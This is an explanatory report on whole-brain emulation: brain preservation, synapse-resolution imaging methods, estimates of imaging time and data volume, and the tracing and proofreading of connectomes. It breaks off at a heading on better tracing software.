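# Whole-brain emulation and models of individual minds: how they would be made, what they would cost and what they could be used for

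## What brain emulation is and the steps it requires

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain finely enough to see how its cells connect, build a computer model with the same connections, and run it. If the copy were good enough, it would behave as the original did, and for the same internal reasons. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) turned the idea into a research programme, listing the technologies it would need and the points at which it could fail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the same subject and found large advances in every part of the work, but no model of any animal, not even a worm, that did well on every measure applied.

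### Neurons, synapses and wiring

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through the brain, and Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?* gives the standard account of how they work. A neuron's branching fibres, or dendrites, pick up chemicals called neurotransmitters from other neurons. These chemicals open channels in the cell's surface, which let ions flow in and out and change the electric charge inside the cell. If the charge crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a pulse down a longer fibre called the axon. The far end of the axon then releases neurotransmitters towards the next cell. The junction between the two cells is called a synapse. Some synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and others make it less likely.

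A connectome is the complete map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and through how many synapses. Brains learn by changing this wiring, a capacity called plasticity. *Storing Memories in Your Synapses* (Halber, 2018) describes two opposite processes. Long-term potentiation strengthens a synapse, typically by adding receptors to the receiving cell, so the same chemical signal has a larger effect from then on. Long-term depression weakens a synapse, and without it synapses would reach their maximum strength and the brain could learn nothing new. On this account, a lasting memory consists of changes in the number, shape and strength of synapses.

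That is why a scan of a dead brain might capture what its owner knew. It also means an emulation needs both the state of the synapses at death and the rules by which they change. A copy with fixed connection strengths, called a frozen-weights emulation, could run but could not learn or form lasting memories.

Most of the sizes below come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the summary that Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) published on their report's website. The worm's neuron count and the human synapse count come from Sandberg and Bostrom.

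| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a worm 1 mm long) | 302 | about 6,200 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | no count yet | 0.08 mm³ |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 50 million | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 million per mm³ | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human | about 86 billion | at least 100 trillion | 1–1.5 million mm³ |

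The number of neurons grows about 500-fold from worm to fly, about 500-fold again from fly to mouse, and about 1,200-fold from mouse to human. Volume matters more than neuron count for imaging the tissue under a microscope, and it grows faster. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the human brain at about 30 million times the volume of a fly's. The figure of 86 billion human neurons is less certain than its constant repetition suggests, though the uncertainty matters little next to a 1,200-fold increase from the mouse. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify the figure and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion.

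### Simulation and emulation

"Emulation" comes from computing. An emulator lets a new machine run an old machine's programs by reproducing what the old processor and memory did with their stored bits. It ignores the currents in the old chips, because those make no difference to the result. Sandberg and Bostrom carried the word over to brains and gave it a fairly exact meaning. Take a system with an internal state *x* that changes from moment to moment according to a rule *f*, under inputs *I*, and that produces outputs *O* through a readout *g*:

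x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state *X*, rule *F* and readout *G*, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a set tolerance. It emulates the first only if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This condition excludes a model whose readout gives the right outputs even though its states change by a different rule.

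Taken literally, the definition is too strict for brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference between two systems grows until they diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then do something the original might have done, though perhaps not what it would have done.

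Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and add that an emulation must match the brain's internal causes "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Their example is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, trained on one person's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary model is a simulation, and they attribute its failure to the diary, which contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. They did not test this example experimentally.

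People use the terms more loosely outside the formal definition, and the same author sometimes uses them inconsistently. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 project, treats language models as successful brain simulations in a guide for newcomers. But in his Asimov Press essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*, he says they are not even simulations, because they work no more like brains than jet aircraft work like birds. The guide's usage fits Sandberg and Bostrom's definition better, since they require only that a simulation's output match the original's.

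Zanichelli and colleagues first defined an emulation as "whole" if it covered at least 90% of a brain's neurons. On their website, they now require 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume. They also grade models on several scales of biological and behavioural accuracy.

A whole-brain emulation does not have to copy a particular individual. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a model that shows the full range of behaviour typical of a species from one that resembles a particular individual's brain more than any other brain and has most of that individual's memories and skills. They rank three further achievements above both: filling a person's social role, having conscious experience, and being a continuation of the original person. They leave these three mostly unexamined because they considered them too poorly understood. "Upload" usually means a running model that somebody takes to copy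 or continue the mind of a particular person, so an emulated fruit fly would not be an upload.

### The assumption behind the programme

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a brain could be copied without first understanding how it thinks, and the whole programme of brain emulation depends on their being right. In their account, the builders need a full inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. Intelligence should then emerge from the running model as it does from the tissue, whether or not the builders can explain how.

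The argument for whole-brain emulation works only if details below some scale can be ignored. Physicists call this scale separation. For example, one can predict how a laser's light grows and decays without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because small eddies keep disturbing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if brains were like turbulence at every scale.

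Experts at a workshop in Oxford in May 2007 took part in an informal poll on how much biological detail an emulation would need. The scale had eleven levels, from abstract information processing down to quantum physics. Most answers fell between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of each cell. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two others suspected that the first emulations might have to represent protein complexes. One informal poll is weak evidence, and later work has not settled the question. Zanichelli and colleagues still list it among the central unsolved problems.

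### The scanning route, step by step

Sandberg and Bostrom group the work into scanning, translation and simulation. Broken down further, the order is this:

1. **Preserve.** Technicians fix the brain with chemicals so that its fine structure stops decaying.
2. **Image.** In the established method they cut the tissue into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The gap at a synapse is only 20 to 30 nanometres wide.
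3. **Trace.** Software aligns the pictures into a solid volume and follows each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct its mistakes. The product is a connectome.
4. **Add the rules.** Modellers give every neuron and synapse equations that govern how it behaves: how much input makes the cell fire, how strongly each synapse acts, how that strength changes with use.
5. **Run.** A computer with enough memory, and fast enough links between its processors, steps the equations forward in time. The model also needs a body, simulated or robotic, and surroundings to sense and act on.
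6. **Test.** Researchers compare the model's activity with recordings that they kept out of the fitting, and its behaviour with the animal's. A mismatch sends them back to an earlier step.

The procedure destroys the brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom found poor prospects for gentler methods. Magnetic resonance imaging, the best non-invasive option, cannot resolve anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres in living tissue, because water molecules drift during the scan. The thinnest axons are more than a hundred times thinner than that. Replacing the living brain piece by piece with artificial parts might reassure people who fear that a copy would not be them. But the parts would have to scan a working brain and connect with it at the same time, so Sandberg and Bostrom do not expect this method to come first.

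Zanichelli and colleagues include a step before preservation, which is to record the brain's activity while the animal is alive. A wiring diagram shows that two neurons connect, but not how often they fire or much of what the connection does. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom left open how much of this a scan could reveal. No experiment covered by the 2025 review had recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once. What a scan can reveal matters most for humans, because recordings of single cells in people usually cover hundreds of neurons out of 86 billion, according to Schons in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. Anyone emulating a human brain will have to infer what most of its cells do from their shape, connections and molecules, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

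### Modelling a person without scanning the brain

A cheaper approach leaves the brain in place. Builders collect data on one person, such as interviews, writings, video or measurements of brain activity, and fit a model that predicts what the person will say or do, or how the brain will respond. The result is often called a digital twin. Language models have made this easy to attempt. Schons expects such a model to match a person's word choices, preferences and opinions better as it receives more of their writing and speech.

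By the definitions above, these models are simulations. Sandberg and Bostrom considered an extreme version, in which a device records a person's sensory experience and actions over a whole life. They thought this was unlikely to yield an emulation, because the record would contain too little information to determine the synapses, but that such records could be used to check an emulation made by scanning. Whether a model works the way the person's brain does may not matter to someone who only wants to predict how the person will vote or what they will buy, but it could matter a great deal to someone who hopes to survive as the model.

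### Where the idea came from and who works on it

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic ones and so gaining "a practical eternity of existence". In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's computer stores its citizens' minds between lives. Ralph Merkle made the first careful technical analysis in 1989. He predicted that a complete analysis of the cellular connections in something as large as a human brain was only a few decades away. By 2025 the largest piece of human brain imaged at synapse resolution was about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, judged that emulating a human brain was likely "a few decades away".

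People want brain emulation for different reasons. Neuroscientists could run any experiment on an emulated brain and then repeat it. Doctors could use one to test drugs or to choose which brain areas to target when treating mental illness, though Schons doesn't expect such models to replace physical trials, just as flight simulation hasn't replaced wind tunnels. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1994 that minds that could be copied like software would transform the economy.

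Others see emulation as a path to machine intelligence, and think its values might be closer to human values because its architecture would be closer to the human brain's. Schons took up the subject mainly for that reason, but has become less sure of it because other AI has developed so fast.

Sandberg and Bostrom list back-up copies and "digital immortality" among the possible benefits of brain emulation, if worries about personal identity can be resolved. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), an MIT Technology Review article, covers technologists who are pursuing survival after death by freezing brains, augmenting living ones or uploading memories. Zanichelli and colleagues exclude consciousness and the preservation of personality from their review.

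The field is tiny for such a large aim. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if related work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included. They say the numbers are hard to determine. They also say they hope to attract new people to the field, and one of them, Philip Shiu, holds shares in Eon Systems, a brain-emulation company.

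## Preserving and imaging a brain at synapse resolution

A brain starts to decay within minutes of losing its blood supply, so anyone scanning it must first stop its chemistry. The usual method is to pump a fixative, most often formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde, through the blood vessels. Both are aldehydes, which lock neighbouring proteins in place by forming bridges between them. Fixation kills any living cells, and nobody can reverse it.

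### What has to survive

Fixed tissue is useful for emulation only if it is traceable, meaning that someone could follow the fibres from each synapse back to their neurons. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, so a brain can look healthy under an ordinary microscope and still be untraceable.

Emulating a brain may require preserving more than its traceable wiring. According to *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial*, 70.5% of the neuroscientists surveyed agreed that long-term memories rest mainly on connection patterns and synaptic strengths. The respondents did not agree on which physical features, or which scale, matter most. A synapse's strength depends partly on its receptors, so it makes sense to preserve its molecules as well as its shape.

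### How damage happens and how it shows

Delay after death causes much of the damage to the brain. Once the heart stops, clots form and the vessels become harder to flush, so the fixative never reaches parts of the brain. Researchers at Nectome, an American company that sells brain preservation, report that in pigs they had to start washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest (*Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, a 2026 preprint). Nectome's founder gives the limit as 12 minutes in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*.

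The founder also describes a case that missed the deadline. A 46-year-old man with motor neurone disease had donated his body, and the founder began pumping fixative through it about 90 minutes after death. The fixative did not reach some regions of the brain. Electron microscope pictures of a region it did reach still showed swollen white spaces around the capillaries and indistinct tissue between the cells. Ken Hayworth, the neuroscientist who started the Brain Preservation Foundation, looked at the pictures and did not think the tissue was traceable. The founder calls it the best-preserved whole human brain they have seen. A company selling preservation has little reason to exaggerate a failure, so this result is easier to believe than its successes in pigs.

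Most donated brains are preserved more slowly, because brain banks commonly immerse them in formaldehyde, which takes a long time to soak through such a large organ, according to *Preservation of cellular structure via immersion fixation in brain banking* (2025). *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue* (2025) explains that imperfect preservation is common in these collections and can make electron microscope images unusable for some purposes. Existing brain banks are therefore a poor source of brains for emulation.

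Even good fixation distorts the tissue. *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation* (Korogod, Petersen and Knott, 2015) compared chemically fixed mouse brain with samples frozen very quickly under high pressure. The chemically fixed tissue had less space between its cells and fewer packets of neurotransmitter docked at its synapses. Neither change breaks a connection, but a modeller estimating a synapse's strength from its appearance would be working from slightly distorted anatomy.

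### Keeping a brain for a century

A fixed brain can keep its shape in fluid for decades, but Garrood, Keberle and colleagues point out in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* (2026) that antibodies gradually bind less well to some of its molecules. Cold would slow this loss, but ice crystals damage the tissue. Cryoprotectants, which work like antifreeze, prevent ice but pull water out of the brain. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (2026), gradual perfusion with cryoprotectant shrank two unfixed mouse brains to 44.5% of normal mass.

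Shrinkage does not necessarily destroy the wiring. In another preprint abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, researchers describe human brain samples preserved this way as dehydrated, but with mostly intact cells and synapses. Diluting the cryoprotectant restored the normal shape of some neurons. But severe dehydration makes it hard to tell whether a fibre is continuous.

Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, published in 2015, avoids most of the shrinkage by fixing the brain first. The fixed tissue holds its shape while cryoprotectant seeps in slowly, and technicians then cool the brain until the fluid turns to glass without forming ice. The Brain Preservation Foundation tested the method for a prize that required the connectome to last more than 100 years, and its *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* come from that test.

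Hayworth watched the procedure on a rabbit and a pig for three days and sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers whenever he was not observing them. He then imaged randomly chosen pieces at resolutions of 8 and 16 nanometres. He and the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung traced neurons through the images and awarded the prize. The results are good evidence for the regions sampled, but nobody has imaged a whole pig brain at this resolution, and the claim that samples would stay stable for a century rests on arguments from chemistry and physics.

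Garrood and colleagues soak the fixed brain in cryoprotectant instead of pumping it in. This needs less equipment but takes much longer, about ten months for a human brain according to *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains*, an earlier account of the protocol. When the researchers froze brains too soon, they saw what looked like ice damage in the white matter.

### What physicians expect from preservation

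Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 334 American physicians in October 2025 for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026). The median estimate was 25.5%, but this is not an estimate of the chance that a preserved patient will live again.

The question described a patient who had been successfully preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, and whose biopsies showed intact structure down to the synapses, including the positions of key molecules. The physicians estimated the probability that the brain still held much of the information behind long-term memory and personality, so that revival might be technically possible "even in the distant future". Because the scenario leaves out nearly everything that goes wrong in practice, the physicians were mostly judging whether structure stores the mind, a question on which they have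 no special expertise.

When asked more simply whether preservation might allow some form of revival, 27.9% of the physicians found it plausible and 47.0% found it implausible. Neuroscientists in an earlier survey by the same researchers gave a median estimate of 40% for preservation under ideal conditions. Physicians who knew more about the procedures gave higher estimates, perhaps because people become more convinced as they learn about them or because enthusiasts read more about them. One of the three researchers works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which suggests some sympathy for the idea.

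Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues know of no country that lets a team begin preservation before the heart stops, even when the patient has chosen an assisted death. This rule makes a large practical difference because the team has a deadline of 12 to 14 minutes. Of the physicians surveyed, 44.3% thought starting before the heart stops should be legal when the patient has chosen an assisted death, and 28.8% thought it should not.

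### Electron microscopy

Connectomics researchers generally want voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate features closer together than about 250 nanometres across or 550 nanometres in depth, because light waves spread out. Electron microscopes resolve far finer detail. Before electron imaging, technicians soak the fixed tissue in osmium or another heavy metal, which makes the cell membranes show up, and then set it in resin for cutting.

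In transmission electron microscopy, a beam passes through slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick. The image of each slice is very sharp, often with 4-nanometre pixels, but the slice's thickness limits the resolution in depth. In scanning electron microscopy, the beam sweeps over a surface and detectors collect the electrons that come off it. Operators can scan slices collected on tape, or scan the face of a solid block, shave it and scan again. A diamond knife removes 25 to 100 nanometres at a time. An ion beam can remove as little as 5 nanometres, which gives voxels that are equally fine in every direction and makes thin fibres easier to follow.

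Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (September 2026) describes how a team from several institutions imaged the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. They cut the nervous system into 66 pieces, then repeatedly scanned the surface of each piece and shaved off a layer about a ten-thousandth of the width of a human hair. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year, and the resulting map has 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections. A mouse brain has about 12,500 times the volume of a fly's brain, so at the same pace the seven microscopes would need something like 10,000 years to image one.

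Microscopes with many beams are much faster. The best commercial model splits its beam into 91 and can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the average rate, including time spent on repairs and changing samples, is 100 to 200 million voxels a second.

Slicing causes most of the typical faults. Slices fold, warp, stain unevenly or go missing, and an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 of them if each is 20 nanometres thick. Shaving avoids folded slices but destroys each layer, so nobody can photograph it again as they could a slice kept on tape. Ion beams also cut unevenly across wide surfaces, which is one reason to divide the tissue into small pieces first.

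Electron microscopy's other weakness is that it reveals little about a neuron's chemistry, such as which neurotransmitter it uses and which receptors and ion channels it has. The images show the membranes and many of the structures inside the cell, but they tend to miss gap junctions, direct electrical links between neurons that are only about 2 nanometres wide. A model of a working brain needs much of this missing information.

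### Expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy reveals finer detail by enlarging the tissue rather than improving the microscope. Researchers infuse fixed tissue with a gel, anchor the proteins to it, break down the structures that hold the tissue together, and add water. The gel swells and moves the proteins apart while keeping their relative positions. The effective resolution is the microscope's resolution divided by the expansion factor, so 16-fold expansion improves a resolution of 250 nanometres to about 16.

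In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues published LICONN, the first method to show that light microscopy can be used to trace every neuron in a block of mammalian brain. They expanded mouse brain tissue about 16-fold and imaged it with a standard confocal microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues give the effective resolution as about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. The reconstruction was about as accurate as those from electron microscopy. The block was only about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and imaging it took 6.5 hours, at about 17 million voxels a second. A 91-beam electron microscope is much faster but also much more complex.

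LICONN's advantage is that it can show specific proteins in the same volume as the wiring. The researchers used antibodies to mark proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and a protein found in gap junctions between astrocytes, one of the brain's non-neuronal cell types. They also trained software to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, which might let later projects skip some rounds of staining. Expansion also works well with protein barcodes, labels that help identify fragments of the same neuron.

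ExA-SPIM, developed at the Allen Institute, is a much faster expansion microscope. It lights up one thin sheet of the gel at a time and records 946 million voxels a second. It has imaged whole mouse brains, expanded threefold, in 24 hours per colour. But even at fourfold expansion, its effective resolution is about 250 nanometres laterally and 750 in depth, which is enough to follow a few labelled neurons over long distances but not to trace every neuron. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, calculated that 24-fold expansion would still leave voxels of about 42 by 42 by 104 nanometres, too coarse for a connectome. A newer lens may bring the lateral resolution down to between 50 and 150 nanometres, which is still too coarse.

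Gels can tear as they expand, or swell slightly more in one place than another, which bends the tissue over long distances. Labels become fainter because the same number of molecules spreads through a larger volume. That volume grows as the cube of the expansion factor, so with 24-fold expansion the microscope has to image 13,824 times as much material. A human brain expanded that much would be more than 3.5 metres long and would have to be cut up, but Collins and colleagues found no reliable method for sectioning the tissue before or after it swells.

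### X-ray microscopy

X-rays pass through several millimetres of tissue, so X-ray imaging could avoid much of the slicing. The beam comes from a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator, and a computer reconstructs the volume from images taken at many angles. In 2020 Kuan and colleagues achieved a resolution finer than 100 nanometres across blocks of 0.3 by 0.2 by 1 millimetre. In 2023 Bosch and colleagues achieved a resolution finer than 40 nanometres and could identify individual synapses. They needed very low temperatures and a radiation-resistant resin because the radiation dose needed for sharper images damages the sample.

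Imaging quickly at that resolution remains an unsolved problem. SYNAPSE, a collaboration across about ten synchrotrons, has reached one cubic millimetre a minute, which would cover a human brain in a little over two years. But its target resolution is 300 nanometres, and a voxel that size has 27,000 times the volume of a 10-nanometre one. Its roadmap includes no plan for imaging synapses. X-ray images also currently contain little molecular information, although researchers are developing methods that identify several labels at once by their fluorescence. X-ray imaging leaves the block whole, so another team can examine it with an electron microscope afterwards.

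### How long a whole brain would take

The time follows from the number of voxels. At 10 nanometres there are 10¹⁵ voxels in a cubic millimetre, and therefore 5 × 10¹⁷ in a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. Take 150 million voxels a second, the middle of the range for a 91-beam microscope:

5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (1.5 × 10⁸ per second) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 105 years

Twenty such microscopes would need about five years. Zanichelli and colleagues say four, because they use the top of the range.

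Real projects may go more slowly. A team led by the Allen Institute planned to use two 91-beam microscopes to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years. At that rate, imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 100 microscopes, though Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 40 to 50. The team's five years include developing the method, so 100 is probably too high.

Imaging a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would produce 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. One microscope would need about 250,000 years to image them, and twenty would need nearly 13,000. Finishing in five years would take about 50,000 microscopes.

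Collins and colleagues made the same comparison using the speeds of published systems. They assumed that a neuron can be traced if the voxels are smaller than 18 nanometres on each side, or smaller than 13 by 13 by 46 nanometres. The table gives the time for a single microscope.

| Method | Effective voxel (nm) | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated transmission microscope (2020) | 4 × 4 × 40 | 1,500 years | 3.6 million years |
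| 61-beam scanning microscope (2024) | 4 × 4 × 33 | 438 years | 1.05 million years |
| Beam-deflection transmission microscope (2024, projected) | 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 | about 200 years | about 490,000 years |
| Fast light-sheet microscope with 24-fold expansion (hypothetical) | 17.7 × 17.7 × 17.7 | 155 years | 373,000 years |
| Light-sheet microscope that dissolves each layer, with 4.5-fold expansion (hypothetical) | 12.4 × 12.4 × 30 | 4.7 years | about 11,400 years |

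The beam-deflection row corrects the 139.6 years that Collins and colleagues give for the mouse brain. Their source projects that four microscopes together would take 37 days per cubic millimetre. That is 148 microscope-days per cubic millimetre, or about 200 years for one microscope to image the whole brain.

The 61-beam microscope took 326 days to image one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which is slower than the 105-year calculation above would suggest. The gap arises because the microscope averaged about 70 million voxels a second, a lower rate than the calculation assumes, and because its voxels had roughly half the volume of the 10-nanometre cubes used there.

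The apparent breakthrough in the last row deserves more suspicion. Wang and colleagues (2024) built a microscope that images the top layer of a gel, dissolves that layer with ultraviolet light, and moves down. In ten days, they imaged a mouse's olfactory bulb, which processes smell. They had expanded the tissue only twofold, and some dendrites and synapses were too blurred to reconstruct. Collins and colleagues assumed that 4.5-fold expansion would fix the blurring without slowing the camera or degrading the stain.

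If it did, the microscope would record about 700 million voxels a second, nearly five times the rate in the 105-year calculation. It would also need only about a fifth as many voxels, because its images would be coarser. Its advantage therefore depends as much on coarser images as on faster imaging, and nobody has shown that software can trace a whole brain from images that coarse.

One automated slicing machine can prepare about 0.16 cubic millimetres of tissue a day, so it would take 8.6 years to slice a mouse brain. Wider blades would shorten that considerably.

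### How much data it would produce

At two bytes per voxel, 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels make 10¹⁸ bytes, or one exabyte. The human figure is 2.4 × 10²¹ bytes, or 2.4 zettabytes, in the middle of the 2 to 2.8 zettabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues give for brains of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres. The existing human sample supports the estimate. Its roughly 1.05 cubic millimetres produced 1.4 petabytes, which scales to about 1.6 zettabytes for a whole brain.

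Collins and colleagues reach much smaller totals, 85.7 petabytes for a mouse and 205.7 exabytes for a human. They assume 18-nanometre voxels, which cuts the number of voxels by a factor of 5.8, and one byte per voxel instead of two. These two assumptions account for the whole difference.

One human brain scan at 10 nanometres would fill about 15% of the world's digital storage, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at roughly 16 zettabytes for 2025. Li and colleagues (2024) compressed electron microscope images as much as 128-fold without spoiling later reconstruction. At that ratio, a human brain scan would take up about 19 exabytes and a mouse brain scan 8 petabytes. Imaging a human brain within a year would produce about 600 terabits a second before compression, less than the raw output of the particle detectors at CERN. Extra molecular labels increase the amount of data, with thirty colours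 producing thirty times as much, but imaging speed is still a much harder limit than storage.

### Why a living brain cannot be scanned this way

Every method that reaches synapse resolution involves a step that would kill a living subject. Electrons cannot travel through a whole brain, so the operator has to fill it with heavy metal and resin, then cut it into slices or shave it away. Expansion microscopy breaks down the tissue's own structure. X-rays could in principle reach deep synapses without cutting, but the radiation needed to resolve them is hard for even dead tissue in special resin to withstand.

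Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is safe for living people, but its resolution is limited to 7.7 micrometres. A voxel that size would have the same volume as about 450 million of the 10-nanometre voxels used above. Functional MRI, which tracks brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen, typically uses voxels a millimetre or more across, and an average cubic millimetre of human brain contains about 70,000 neurons.

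In living tissue, light microscopy has a resolution of 250 nanometres, about five times the width of the thinnest axons. Expansion cannot improve this because it works only on dead tissue. Brain tissue also scatters light, which in mice limits sharp images of single cells to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, while a human brain is about 140 millimetres wide. The best optical recordings also require surgical access to the brain and genetic modification to make neurons glow when they are active, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider unworkable in people at present.

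## Tracing neurons through the images

To turn a stack of microscope images into a connectome, researchers must work out which outlines in neighbouring images belong to the same cell, and where the cells meet at synapses. Doing this by hand for the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* took 16 years, according to *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026). Software now does most of the tracing, but correcting its mistakes by hand still takes longer than any other step.

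### From pictures to a wiring diagram

Software first aligns the pictures, shifting and warping each one until it fits its neighbours. The fit is rarely perfect. When the male fly's 66 pieces were reassembled on the computer, narrow gaps remained between them. Michał Januszewski of Google explains in IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the team used a generative model to make the seams disappear. The model fills the gaps with a plausible guess, so a fibre that crosses a seam could be joined to the wrong fibre on the other side.

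Lost slices cause similar trouble. *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs* describes a block of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, in which 39 of 2,048 slices are missing. Five of them are consecutive, leaving a gap of about 225 nanometres, more than four times the width of the thinnest axons.

The next step is segmentation, in which software assigns every voxel to a cell. In one common method, a neural network estimates how likely two nearby voxels are to lie inside the same cell. The estimate is high within a fibre and low across a membrane. Another program then groups the voxels that are likely to share a cell. Engineers usually tune it to leave each neuron in many fragments, and a later program joins the fragments that seem to belong to the same neuron.

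Separate networks find the synapses and identify which cell sends and which receives. For a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome* gives a precision of 96% (4% of the synapses the software marked were not real) and a recall of 89% (it missed 11% of the real ones). When the software assigned synapses to pairs of cells, it was right 98% of the time. Detection is less accurate for inhibitory synapses, so a model built directly from such a map could have too little inhibition.

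Finally, researchers sort the neurons into named types by their shapes and synaptic partners. A modeller can then apply what an experiment found in one cell to every other cell of its type. The male fly has 11,691 types, according to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*, and 262 types occur in only one sex. In flies, software can also predict most neurons' main neurotransmitter from the electron microscope images, which recovers some of the chemistry that the images don't show directly.

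### Merges and splits

Segmentation produces two kinds of error. Merge errors, which join parts of two different cells, tend to do more harm than split errors, which break one cell into pieces.

Suppose that neurons A and B each receive 2,000 synapses and make 2,000 more onto other cells. Their axons touch at one point, and the software joins them there by mistake. The map now shows one cell with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, and it is unclear which neuron each of the 8,000 synapses belongs to. In a running model, signals arriving at A would also leave through B, and signals arriving at B would also leave through A. That adds 8 million false routes from input to output (2 × 2,000 × 2,000) to the 8 million real ones.

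Suppose the software instead cuts a twig with 40 output synapses off A. The map loses 1% of A's connections and gains no false ones. A cut close to the cell body would lose far more, but a proofreader can often spot it because the neuron is left without an axon. Two merged neurons are harder to spot because they may look like one large cell.

This is why engineers prefer too many fragments to too few. For the same reason, proofreaders working on an earlier map of part of the fly brain began by looking for oddly shaped cells and separating the large merges (*A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*). They then joined the biggest remaining pieces into whole neurons.

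### How much work people have done

Proofreading the complete brain of a female fruit fly took an estimated 33 person-years. Scientists, hired proofreaders and volunteers did the work on an online platform called FlyWire, and the first version of the map, published in 2024, contains 139,255 proofread neurons. For the male fly's brain and nerve cord, 29 experts put in about 44 person-years over three years, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. At 2,000 working hours a year, both projects spent about half an hour on each neuron.

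Mammalian neurons are larger than fly neurons and take much longer to proofread. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex* (Shapson-Coe et al., 2024) reports that each neuron proofread in a cubic millimetre of human tissue took over 3.5 hours. The team fully proofread 104 of about 16,000 neurons. Finishing the rest at that pace would take about 28 person-years, nearly as long as the whole female fly took. Multiplying 3.5 hours by 86 billion neurons gives 150 million person-years for a human brain. That figure is very rough. It may be too high because many human neurons are small, or too low because most axons in the sample ran off the edge of the block and were not followed to their ends.

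The best-studied piece of mammalian brain is a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex from the MICrONS project. It contains more than 200,000 cells, of which roughly 84,000 are neurons, and news reports sometimes confuse the two figures. Most of the other cells are glia, the brain's supporting cells. Because some slices were lost, the researchers had to reconstruct the block in separate parts, and they proofread only the largest.

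Proofreaders had made 1,046,656 edits by September 2024, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this produced about 1,500 proofread cells. That is about 700 edits per cell, and even if all 1,500 are neurons, they are less than 2% of the neurons in the block. Some are much more complete than others because teams corrected the cells they needed for their own studies. The mouse dataset therefore has a nearly complete set of images and automatic tracings, but only a small number of reliable neurons.

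### Better software: PATHFINDER

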